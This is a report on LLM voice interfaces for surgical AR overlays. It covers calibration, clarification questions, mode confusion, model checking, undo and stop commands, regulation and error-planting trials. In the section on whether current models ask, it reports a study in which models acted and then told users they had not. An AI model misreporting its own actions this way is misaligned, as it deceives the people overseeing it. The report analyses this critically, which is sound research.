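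The same failure could well occur here, because a forgotten instruction in the context resembles one of those hints. Suppose the LLM omits the splenic vein because the surgeon hid it earlier, but its explanation gives distance as the reason. The surgeon replies that "near" means within two centimetres and considers the matter settled. The old instruction is still in the context, and the surgeon now has both an incomplete overlay and a wrong idea of how the system works.

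A convincing explanation may also make people give up a correct judgement. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology doctors could inspect the LLM's sources, but some still abandoned a right answer for the LLM's wrong one.

People seem to engage more with a proposal than with a permission prompt. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than caught errors, and plans come up far less often than prompts. Still, the difference suggests that a surgeon might review the model's reasoning properly if it appeared once, before a decision such as what to resect, rather than after every request.

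The most useful parts of an explanation are those that the surgeon or the software can check. Ordinary software can look up "14 mm" in the 3D model and flag a mismatch, but nobody in the operating room can check "So I left it out", because it is a claim about the LLM. The two sentences would also take more than eight seconds to read aloud. A surgeon could save that time by asking for reasons only when the overlay looks odd, but it may not look odd when a vein is missing.

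## Can a probabilistic interpreter tell when it should ask?

Asking the surgeon to confirm only the doubtful requests would save time and make the surgeon less likely to say "yes" automatically. If an LLM interpreter interprets 94 of 100 requests correctly and could identify most of the other six, the surgeon would hear a handful of questions instead of 100. To identify the doubtful requests, the system needs an estimate of how likely each interpretation is to be right.

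### Calibration

A system's confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of the commands it interprets with 90% confidence, it should get 90% right. The invented example below covers 200 commands with an overall error rate of 6%.

| Confidence | Commands | Errors if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 1 |
| 95% | 80 | 4 |
| 65% | 20 | 7 |

By asking about the 20 least certain commands, this system would raise seven of its 12 errors with the surgeon.

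To tell when to ask, the interpreter needs calibrated confidence scores that are also lower for commands it gets wrong than for those it gets right. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a system that gives every command the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. If this interpreter assigned 94% to all 200 commands, that figure would match its average accuracy but would not help it choose which commands to ask about.

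### Scores from the recogniser and the model

VISA's speech recogniser, Whisper, already scores each transcript by its average log-probability per token, and Park and colleagues set it to filter out transcripts scoring below −2.0. That cut-off corresponds to a typical token probability of only about 14%, so it removes noise but lets through many doubtful transcripts.

A stricter cut-off might catch a misheard vessel name, but the score measures only how well the words fit the sound. It can be low even when the final action is right, as when the LLM corrects "city" to "CT", and high even when the LLM misreads a perfect transcript.

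The LLM's token probabilities relate more closely to its choice of commands. Suppose the model has written calls to show the portal and superior mesenteric veins, and must now either stop or add the splenic vein. If it gives stopping a probability of 0.7 and every other token in the output has a probability close to 1, multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.7 for the whole output. Averaging them over 20 tokens gives about 0.98, which obscures the model's uncertainty about whether to stop.

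*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compares such signals on eight small open models, including two smaller versions of the Gemma 3 model that VISA uses. It measures how often a randomly chosen correct call received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

| Signal | Score on all four types of task combined |
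|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.76 |
| Lowest single token probability | 0.72 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.72 |
| The model's judgement of its own call | 0.68 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 |

The product of the probabilities ranked calls best but was underconfident, while the lowest single probability was the best calibrated. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a developer with enough labelled examples can rescale the scores. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so it can't fix a score that is as high for wrong calls as for right ones.

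When the models declined the 30% of calls they were least sure about, accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest tasks and from 79% to 86% on the hardest. If a system asked the surgeon a question instead of declining, 30 questions per 100 requests would cover about five of the eight errors on simple tasks and 11 of the 21 on hard ones. That is useful, but the system would still act on a third to a half of its errors without asking.

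Ye and colleagues also gave the models 240 requests that the available function could not satisfy. Each model still produced a function call for some of these requests, from 37 to 215 depending on the model. Token probabilities helped to flag these calls too.

### Confidence written as text

VISA's orchestrator, the LLM that chooses which part of the software runs next, writes a probability beside each option. The software gives zero to any option the LLM leaves out, then picks the option with the highest probability. Park and colleagues describe these probabilities as a quantitative measure of confidence.

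The confidence numbers an LLM writes need not be calibrated. When it writes "0.9", it is producing characters that plausibly continue the text. The model also assigns a separate probability to those characters. Neither number has to match how often such choices are right, and the written one is tied to actual outcomes only if someone trains or adjusts the model against them. Poor calibration does little harm while VISA only picks the largest number, because only the order matters. It would matter if the system asked the surgeon whenever the number fell below 0.98.

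The confidence a language model states in writing can be badly wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered two sets of 500 questions that each required several facts. It gave more than 50% confidence to 85% of its wrong answers on one set and 92% on the other. After calibration training, those shares fell to 13% and 4%. The model is old, but such a large drop suggests that developers can train away much of this overconfidence, at least for the kind of question they train on.

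More information can also make a model overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports this effect in AI agents that use tools such as web search, which bring in noisy evidence. A surgical interpreter may have patient records and guidelines in its prompt, so developers would have to check its calibration with that material included.

### Asking the model ten times

Another approach is to run the same request several times and, if the function calls differ, ask the surgeon what was meant. This works when the model alternates between two readings, but it measures only consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Ye and colleagues give an example in which one model added an unwanted year, 1882, to a request. All ten extra samples repeated the mistake, differing only in punctuation that had no effect.

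This is more likely in function calls than in ordinary prose, because the permitted functions and names limit what the model can output. The average token probability was 0.97 in function calls and 0.71 in answers to general questions. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and the resulting signal did slightly worse than the token probabilities of a single answer.

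### Keeping every plausible interpretation

Conformal prediction sets the confidence cut-off from examples whose right answers are known, so it works even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced it for robots that plan with an LLM. Their system, KnowNo, has the LLM list up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model gives each option.

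The developers first collect N example requests and record how much probability, f, the model gave to the correct option in each. The error score is 1 − f. If they will accept a failure rate of ε, they sort the scores and take the one at this position, rounded up:

(N + 1) × (1 − ε)

With 99 examples and a failure rate of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It acts if one option remains and asks if several do. The probabilities below are invented.

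| Request | CT scan | 3D model | Other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Axial zoom in" | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Zooms in on the CT scan |
| "Zoom in" after a mixture of commands | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Asks "CT or 3D model?" |
| "Zoom in" after three CT commands, while the surgeon is looking at the 3D model | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Zooms in on the CT scan, wrongly |

The method guarantees that the correct option will be among those kept at least 95% of the time, provided new requests resemble the examples. Because this is an average over all requests, a system could meet it by being right almost every time on plain commands while often failing on rare, ambiguous ones. Representative examples are also harder to collect because each request in an operation changes the context of the next.

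A weak model meets the guarantee by asking for help very often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, a mobile robot received deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls. Asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but the robot asked in 67% of cases. If it had used an early GPT-3.5 model instead, it would have asked in 86%.

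Five failures in 100 would also be little better than the LLM's 6% error rate in the manikin study. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 0.5% would require at least 199 examples, and the interpreter would probably have to ask many more questions. Collecting the examples is feasible, since Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label a set for single-step tasks. But the guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right option when asked, which surgeons sometimes won't do.

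### Do current models ask?

A model can detect an ambiguous request and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, even the models that asked most often requested clarification for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked even less often when they were also given background passages.

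This suggests that developers should check for ambiguity in a separate step. But many of the models classified clear questions as ambiguous, particularly without background passages, so a surgeon would hear many unnecessary requests for clarification.

Newer models do better when they have tools to operate, but they are still unreliable. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the model should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, means it should refuse or ask. A model passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so a model that always acted or always asked would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Where the instructions were ambiguous, it passed only a third, and no model passed more than 53%.

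The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only reported information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then told the user they had not. The companies have since released newer models, but better general ability may not solve the problem. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back.

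Whether the interpreter should ask also depends on what it is unsure about. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates ambiguity in a request from the language model's lack of knowledge. Only the surgeon can say whether "near the tumour" means one centimetre or two, but the software should look up the distance to the splenic vein in the 3D model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model rate the request separately from its chosen action. On its scale, zero means the request specifies every detail and 0.5 means the model would have to guess an unstated preference. These ratings are also written numbers, so they need the same checks.

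*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, seldom asked when an instruction was ambiguous. The questions they did ask often came after they had acted, to check that they had done the right thing. A robot arm shouldn't move first and check afterwards, but an overlay could show the veins within one centimetre and then ask whether to include those within two.

### When is a question worth asking?

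Whether to ask depends on the cost of the question as well as the chance of an error. Let p be the chance that the interpretation is wrong, L the expected loss from an error, K the cost of asking, and h the share of wrong proposals that the surgeon approves anyway. The expected costs are:

without a question: p × L

with a question: K + p × h × L

The question is worthwhile when the first is larger. Rearranging gives:

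p > K / ((1 − h) × L)

To put numbers on this, suppose the surgeon notices 80% of wrong overlays and loses 20 seconds correcting each one. The other 20% go unnoticed and cost ten minutes each on average, since most do no harm and a few do a lot. The expected loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 600 = 136 seconds. Time is a crude measure of harm to a patient, but it puts both sides of the comparison in the same unit. A very short question costs 2 seconds. Air traffic controllers left 11 to 40% of wrong readbacks uncorrected, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for h. The threshold is then:

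2 / (0.7 × 136) = 0.021

The system should ask whenever the chance of a misinterpretation is above about 2.1%. Other assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | K (seconds) | h | L (seconds) | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 | 0.3 | 136 | 2.1% |
| Surgeon catches every wrong proposal | 2 | 0 | 136 | 1.5% |
| Surgeon approves 60% of wrong proposals | 2 | 0.6 | 136 | 3.7% |
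| Surgeon approves 86% of wrong proposals | 2 | 0.86 | 136 | 11% |
| Full yes-or-no question | 5 | 0.3 | 136 | 5.3% |
| Zoom that is easy to undo | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 57% |
| Robot arm, with an average loss of one hour | 2 | 0.3 | 3,600 | 0.08% |

In Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, 86% of testers let a dangerous command through. At that rate, under the rule, the interpreter should ask fewer questions because they prevent few errors, even though the errors are just as harmful.

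A dangerous function lowers the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a group of commands has an error rate below 0.08%, a developer would need to observe about 3,800 of them without an error. Until then, it makes sense for the interpreter to ask every time. Even showing that the error rate is below 2.1% would take about 140 error-free commands.

In the earlier example with 200 commands, the system would follow the rule by asking about the 95% and 65% groups, which make up half of all commands. With the same values for K, h and L, the total expected loss would be about 13 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for asking every time and 27 for never asking. Selective asking therefore saves little here compared with asking every time, although halving the number of questions might also keep surgeons more attentive. If the system gave every command the same 94% confidence, it would ask every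 time, because the estimated 6% chance of error is above the threshold.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies the same general idea, the value of information, to spoken dialogue, and recent work extends it to LLM agents. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty is a special case of this approach, in which asking has no downside and the consequences of acting are ignored. A system built that way would ask about a harmless zoom as readily as about a robot arm movement. *Value of Information* (2026) weighs the possible benefit of a question, but relies on probabilities stated by the LLM. If those are badly calibrated, the correct formula will still produce the wrong decision about whether to ask.

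### Confident misreadings

No rule for when to ask can catch a misreading to which the system assigns a high probability of being correct. If the system estimates p, the probability that its reading is wrong, at 0.5%, it acts without asking, even if the surgeon meant something else.

Suppose an LLM interpreter makes six errors per 100 requests and asks the surgeon to confirm only when its confidence is low. If a third to a half of the errors have high confidence, as in Ye and colleagues' tests, and surgeons approve 30% of the wrong proposals they are asked about, between 3.2 and 3.9 errors will get through. Asking about every request would reduce that to 1.8, if surgeons stayed equally attentive. A larger model might separate right from wrong interpretations better than the small models in those tests did.

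Some current models have become much better at admitting that they don't know a fact. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test, introduced in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier version, down from 92% for its predecessor.

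These rates concern factual questions, and a model that declines to guess an obscure date can still guess what a surgeon means by "near". However, the wide gap between leading models suggests that how readily a model guesses depends heavily on its training, so developers could presumably train an interpreter to be more cautious about commands.

Even a perfectly calibrated interpreter could miss an error caused by a forgotten instruction. If a surgeon forgets having asked to leave out the splenic vein, that earlier request still makes a display without the vein the most probable reading of the next request, so the model's uncertainty would be low. The system would need some evidence of the surgeon's false belief to detect that it should ask.

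## Which forms of feedback and design limits keep errors visible?

A headset display could remind a surgeon of a forgotten instruction. Pilots also forget which modes are active, and Sarter and Woods reviewed ways cockpit designers could address this: reducing the number of modes, changing pilot training, improving displays, adding sounds or vibration, keeping a visible history, or adding forcing functions, which block an action until the user corrects a problem. They warned that researchers had barely begun to study which of these work.

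### Cockpit remedies in the operating room

A cockpit designer can remove a mode by deleting it from the software. An LLM interpreter's modes come from its context, so its designer has to shorten the context to remove one. But without its memory of recent commands, VISA would have much less information for deciding whether "zoom in" refers to the CT scan or the 3D model.

Another option is to turn lasting instructions into settings. When the surgeon says to leave the splenic vein out for now, the LLM could output a call such as exclude(splenic vein). Ordinary software would then store the exclusion, list it on the display and delete the original sentence from the chat. The instruction would still create a mode, but the surgeon could see it on the display and cancel it. If the LLM failed to recognise the instruction as lasting, the vein would reappear at the next request for nearby vessels,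 so the error would at least be visible.

A mode display has to distinguish states that lead to different behaviour. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a car whose controls did not. One rainy night Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour, then pressed the accelerator to drive at 60. Ten miles later he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, and when the car slowed to just below 40 the cruise control took over. He lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to take over or merely switched on, so even a driver who fully understood the system could not have predicted from them what the car would do.

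The headset could show what "zoom in" will act on with a label such as "Zoom: CT". But if the LLM still chooses the target when it interprets the command, the label could be wrong. To make the label reliable, the software, rather than the LLM, would have to set the target and change it only when the surgeon names another one.

Sarter and Woods also suggested a display that traces what the automation has done and what it will do next. Past actions are easy to show, for example as "10:42 Splenic vein left out", but future ones are much harder because nobody can compute what an LLM will do with a sentence the surgeon hasn't spoken yet.

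Sounds and vibration can reach someone whose eyes are busy. The "OK" in Javaheri and colleagues' headset carries too little information, but software could play a distinct tone whenever a request removes a structure the surgeon didn't mention. The tone would alert the surgeon if the interpreter hid the veins in response to a request for the arteries. It would not reveal that the splenic vein was already hidden, and it would add to the many tones already in an operating room.

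Some pilots in the simulator could explain the autothrottle afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted training to have pilots apply their knowledge in realistic situations, including rare ones. Surgeons could practise with deliberately wrong overlays and learn to name the vessels when completeness matters. But no course can cover every context, and its lessons may go out of date when the supplier updates the model. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even the trained doctors, which suggests that training alone may not be enough.

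### Can an LLM work out what the surgeon meant?

Some forcing functions need little intelligence because they only ignore illegal commands or make them impossible to enter. Others try to work out what the user meant and turn it into a legal action. Sarter and Woods pointed out that forcing functions work only if each intention has just one legal action, or if the machine can infer the intention and compare it with the user's input. A machine that can't infer intentions would have to question almost every action, often at the wrong moment.

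LLMs infer intentions far better than the automation of 1993 did. VISA, for example, changed "city" to "CT". But a forcing function must compare two separate things, which in a cockpit would be the pilot's knob setting and the machine's estimate of what the pilot wants. An LLM interpreter derives the command from its estimate of what the surgeon wants, so the two will usually agree even when the estimate is wrong, and the comparison will then miss the error.

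A second LLM could provide another estimate, but two models given the same sentence and context may well make the same mistake. If the second model repeats three of the first model's six errors per 100 requests, comparing their outputs can expose at most the other three. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as distances in the 3D model or the direction of the surgeon's gaze, would be more independent.

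A forcing function can also rely on the machine's state alone. If the surgeon has frozen the 3D model and later asks to see a vessel, the software could hold the request until the surgeon says "marker tracking" or "keep frozen". The software doesn't have to infer anything, because an out-of-date position is a problem for almost any request about anatomy.

### Showing what is on the overlay

A command describes a change, so a surgeon who hears "Showing the portal vein" has to remember what was already on the display to know the result. A panel that shows the resulting state removes the need to remember. After a request for the veins near the tumour, it might contain:

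| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Shown | Tumour, portal vein, superior mesenteric vein (new) |
| Hidden, within 2 cm of the tumour | Splenic vein |
| Left out at your request | Splenic vein, since 10:42 |
| Position | Following the marker |
| Reverse the last change | Say "undo" |

The software should take the first line from the objects the headset is drawing. A list copied from the function call would repeat the flaw of the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's actual position. The second line comes from distances in the 3D model. The position line is needed because a correct list of vessels is little use if the model is frozen in the wrong place.

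The "new" label should stay until the next request. Boeing's green boxes disappeared after a short time, and pilots missed many of the mode changes the boxes marked. Highlighting also shows only changes, so the surgeon needs the second line to discover a vein that was hidden before the request and is still hidden afterwards.

"Undo" should be a fixed command that restores the previous set of structures without involving the LLM. The software should also delete the mistaken exchange from the chat, because the LLM may otherwise use it to interpret the next request. It should delete only that exchange, whereas Javaheri and colleagues' system discarded the whole chat after a correction.

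Undo helps only with errors that the surgeon notices. In the earlier example, the average time lost to a wrong overlay was 136 seconds. Surgeons noticed 80% of the wrong overlays and took 20 seconds to correct each one. If undo cut the correction time to three seconds, the average loss would fall only to 122 seconds. If the panel halved the share of unnoticed errors and corrections still took 20 seconds, the average loss would fall to 78 seconds.

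All this text adds to the clutter in the surgeon's view. The keyword list of Javaheri and colleagues includes six arteries and four veins, so a complete panel would have at least ten entries. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one line in view, away from the wound, that lists only the nearby hidden vessels. The surgeon could say "status" to see the rest. The line should be permanent because a surgeon who doesn't suspect an omission has no reason to ask.

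The AR interface in *AR-Supported Supervision of Conditional Autonomous Robots* (Schreiter, Schott and colleagues, 2022) divides the display in a similar way. It is designed for a future robot that drills into a patient's vertebrae to place screws while a surgeon supervises. A status bar across the top always shows the current step, the operation's progress, the instrument, the robot's state and the patient's details. A separate panel shows the CT images and the planned drill path, and the surgeon can switch its layers on and off. The surgeon can also preview the next stages of drilling with a slider, and start, stop or continue the robot by voice.

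Schreiter and colleagues built a prototype with a robot arm and a mock drill but did not evaluate it with users. They caution that people can overlook virtual objects in mixed reality, and surgeons could overlook a status bar in the same way. Their preview is possible because the robot follows a plan, so it would not work for an overlay whose next change depends on what the surgeon says next.

### Searching for disagreements by computer

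Designers can find some mode confusions before anyone uses a system. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. In a technique called model checking, a program then tries every possible sequence of inputs on both and reports any sequence that makes them differ.

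Rushby applied the program to a surprise from a NASA simulator study. A captain had set the autopilot to climb and level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbed to about 5,500 feet. A pilot could reasonably assume that the limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it. Given that mental model, the program found the sequence in 0.24 seconds. When Rushby entered a repair that other researchers had proposed, the program found another surprise that the repair had introduced.

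As a smaller example, suppose the machine has three states for the splenic vein: shown, hidden and excluded. An excluded vein is invisible, like a hidden one, but requests for all the veins do not include it. The table gives the next state after each command.

| Current state | "Splenic vein on" | "Splenic vein off" | "Leave out splenic vein" | "Veins on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | Hidden | Excluded | Shown |
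| Hidden | Shown | Hidden | Excluded | Shown |
| Excluded | Shown | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The surgeon's mental model has only two states, shown and hidden, and treats "leave out splenic vein" as just another way to say "splenic vein off". Starting with the vein on display, the program would find this sequence:

| Surgeon says | Machine's state | State in the surgeon's mind | Vein on the overlay? | Vein expected? |
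|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Shown | Shown | Yes | Yes |
| "Leave out splenic vein" | Excluded | Hidden | No | No |
| "Veins on" | Excluded | Shown | No | Yes |

Three machine states and two mental states make six pairs, but only four can occur under these rules. In one of the four, the surgeon expects a vein that isn't there. The two models diverge at the first command, but the overlay doesn't show this until the second, which might come ten minutes later. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives an abstract example with the same kind of delay.

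A label that says "left out" would let the surgeon correct the false belief. Rushby tested a similar remedy. He first added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the altitude limit could flip at any moment, and the program found numerous errors. He then added a light that showed whether the limit was armed, and a pilot who checked it before every action. The program found no disagreement after any of that pilot's actions. The label would work as well as the light only if the surgeon read it as consistently.

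Free-form speech has too many possible contexts for such a table, and vague expectations also make mode confusion harder to detect. Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion as a machine doing something safety-relevant that the user's mental model rules out, or failing to do something that the mental model requires. A surgeon who expects the LLM to show "some of the nearby veins" has a mental model that rules out very little, so a check based on this definition would not flag an overlay that omits the splenic vein. Bredereke and Lankenau recommend making machines as deterministic as possible because people struggle to keep track of several possible outcomes.

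Model checking can still cover the fixed set of functions behind the LLM. The designer treats the LLM as a source that may issue any permitted function call at any time, then checks that the panel always matches the overlay, or that "stop" always halts the robot. This allows more behaviour than a real LLM would produce, but Rushby explains that this is safe for properties of this kind, because if the loose description never breaks the rule, a stricter one won't either. The result holds however badly the LLM misreads a request, but it doesn't show whether the function call was the one the surgeon wanted.

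The mental model is the hardest part to get right. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider people much harder to model than machines or their surroundings. Bredereke and Lankenau checked an automated wheelchair against the beliefs of Lankenau, who knew it well. The search covered about 100,000 states and found two problems that were new to them. One was Lankenau's mistaken belief that the chair straightened its steering whenever it stopped. After they resolved both problems, the program proved that no others remained, but the proof applied only to his mental model as it was then.

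Some flaws can be found without a mental model. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) searched a specification for ambiguities that could confuse a driver. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface.

### Limiting what a misreading can do

A well-chosen function can make an error easier to see as well as less harmful. In Javaheri and colleagues' system, the LLM read the distances in its prompt and chose the vessels, so it could leave one out. With a function such as showNear(veins, 2 cm), ordinary software would choose the vessels instead. The LLM could still pick the wrong distance, but the panel would display that distance.

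The function is typed, so it accepts only a kind of structure followed by a length. The designer can also restrict the length to a sensible range. A wrong value can still fall within the range, so equipment may also need a limit on how much each command can change a setting. If a lamp is at 50% and the LLM mistakenly outputs 90%, a limit of 20 percentage points per command would stop the change at 70%.

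How freely the LLM may act should depend on whether someone can reverse the result.

| Action | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| Show or hide a vessel | Run at once and offer undo |
| Save a light setting over an old one | Run at once but keep the old setting |
| Change the lamp's brightness | Limit the range and the step, and display the new value |
| Move an instrument | Require a fixed command or a physical control |

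Overlays only partly fit the first row, because undo can't reverse a cut that relied on a wrong overlay. A display should therefore be checked before it guides a cut.

The command to stop a moving machine should bypass the LLM. The ultrasound robot took nearly three seconds to respond to speech, long enough for an arm moving at one centimetre a second to travel almost three centimetres. A separate recogniser could listen for the stop command continuously, without a wake word. Its acceptance threshold could also be lower than for other commands, because an unwanted stop usually does less harm than a missed one. A physical button is still necessary in case the room is too noisy for speech recognition.

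"Stop" should also mean the same thing everywhere. In Javaheri and colleagues' keyword interface, it only stops the CT images from scrolling. If the same headset controlled a robot, a surgeon who said "stop" to halt the arm might only stop the images. The designer also has to decide what a safe stop is, since an arm holding tissue should keep its position and not let go.

### Combining keywords with free speech

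Javaheri and colleagues propose a hybrid system that uses fixed commands for routine or precise tasks and an LLM for requests that need context or a time-consuming decision. The surgeon would switch between them, and a sound or visual cue would signal which one is active.

The cue is necessary because the hybrid adds a mode. If the portal vein is on display, saying "portal vein" to the keyword interface hides it, but an LLM would probably interpret the same words as a request to show it. A surgeon who is wrong about which interface is active could therefore get the opposite of what they wanted. Replacing the toggles with explicit commands would remove this conflict, because "portal vein on" can mean the same thing in both interfaces.

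The designer also has to decide what happens to speech that matches no fixed command. If it goes to the LLM, the LLM might wrongly correct a garbled "splenic vein on" to "splenic artery on". The hybrid would then lose the visible failures that made the fixed commands worth keeping.

A safer design would require the word "Assistant" at the start of every free-form request and either treat other speech as a fixed command or ignore it. The surgeon then chooses the mode within each request and has no setting to remember. If noise drowns out "Assistant", the rest of the request should fail visibly, provided that a fixed command must match everything the surgeon said. If a partial match were enough, "hide everything except the portal vein" could trigger the command for the portal vein.

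### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act covers several of these safeguards in general terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of a high-risk system should be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they should also understand what the system can and can't do. A state panel, undo and a stop word would all help, but Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate.

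These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the date for high-risk AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the Commission has also proposed making medical-device law the main framework for such products.

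Medical devices are also covered by an international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, under which manufacturers identify how people could misuse an interface and cause harm, then test the finished design with users in those situations. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 human factors guidance takes a similar approach and recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. A test of that size can reveal common problems but can't show that a miss rate is low. If 15 surgeons each saw one wrong overlay and all of them noticed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. By the earlier estimates, that is close to the point where an LLM would lose its advantage over keywords.

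### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers could measure the miss rate by planting misinterpretations in a simulated operation on a manikin. The software would alter a few function calls before they reached the headset, so the researchers would know which overlays were wrong.

The researchers would then need to find out what the surgeons had noticed. Sarter and Woods distrusted people's ratings of their own awareness and warned that stopping a simulation to ask questions draws attention to whatever the questions mention. They preferred to include events that would change an operator's behavior if the operator noticed them. In this test, the surgeon could mark the intended cut on the manikin before each step, and the researchers would choose errors that should change the mark or prompt a correction.

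| Request | Planted error | Sign that the surgeon noticed |
|---|---|---|
| "Show the veins near the tumour" | The splenic vein is missing | Asks for the vein or marks a cut that avoids it |
| "Show the superior mesenteric vein" | The artery of the same name appears | Corrects the display |
| "Show the arteries" | The veins disappear | Asks for the veins again |
| "Show all the veins", after an earlier exclusion | One vein stays hidden | Cancels the exclusion |

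Each surgeon might make 40 requests with each interface, four of them with planted errors, since many more errors would put surgeons on their guard. Thirty surgeons would then face 120 planted errors per interface. If they missed six with keywords (5%) and 27 with the LLM (22.5%), the 95% confidence intervals would be about 2 to 11% and 16 to 31%, respectively. The real uncertainty would be somewhat greater because responses from the same surgeon are likely to be similar, but the gap would still be hard to attribute to chance.

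The planted errors also need to reflect the mistakes each interface really makes. Two other surgeons could check the recordings of the unaltered requests to establish how common each type is. Suppose half of the LLM's natural errors are rejections, which everyone notices. Another 30% are wrong vessels, which surgeons miss 10% of the time, and the remaining 20% are omissions, which they miss half the time. The overall miss rate would be:

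0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 13%

Half of the requests should name the vessels and half should only describe them, because surgeons probably check a display better when they already have a list in mind. Running the test with and without the state panel would show whether the panel is worth its space. The researchers should also count how often surgeons reject a correct overlay, since a surgeon who rejected every overlay would never miss an error but would get little work done.

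Interviewing surgeons afterwards, with a recording of the overlay, would help with the doubtful cases. A surgeon who saw that the splenic vein was missing but decided it didn't matter for that cut would leave the same mark on the manikin as one who didn't notice.
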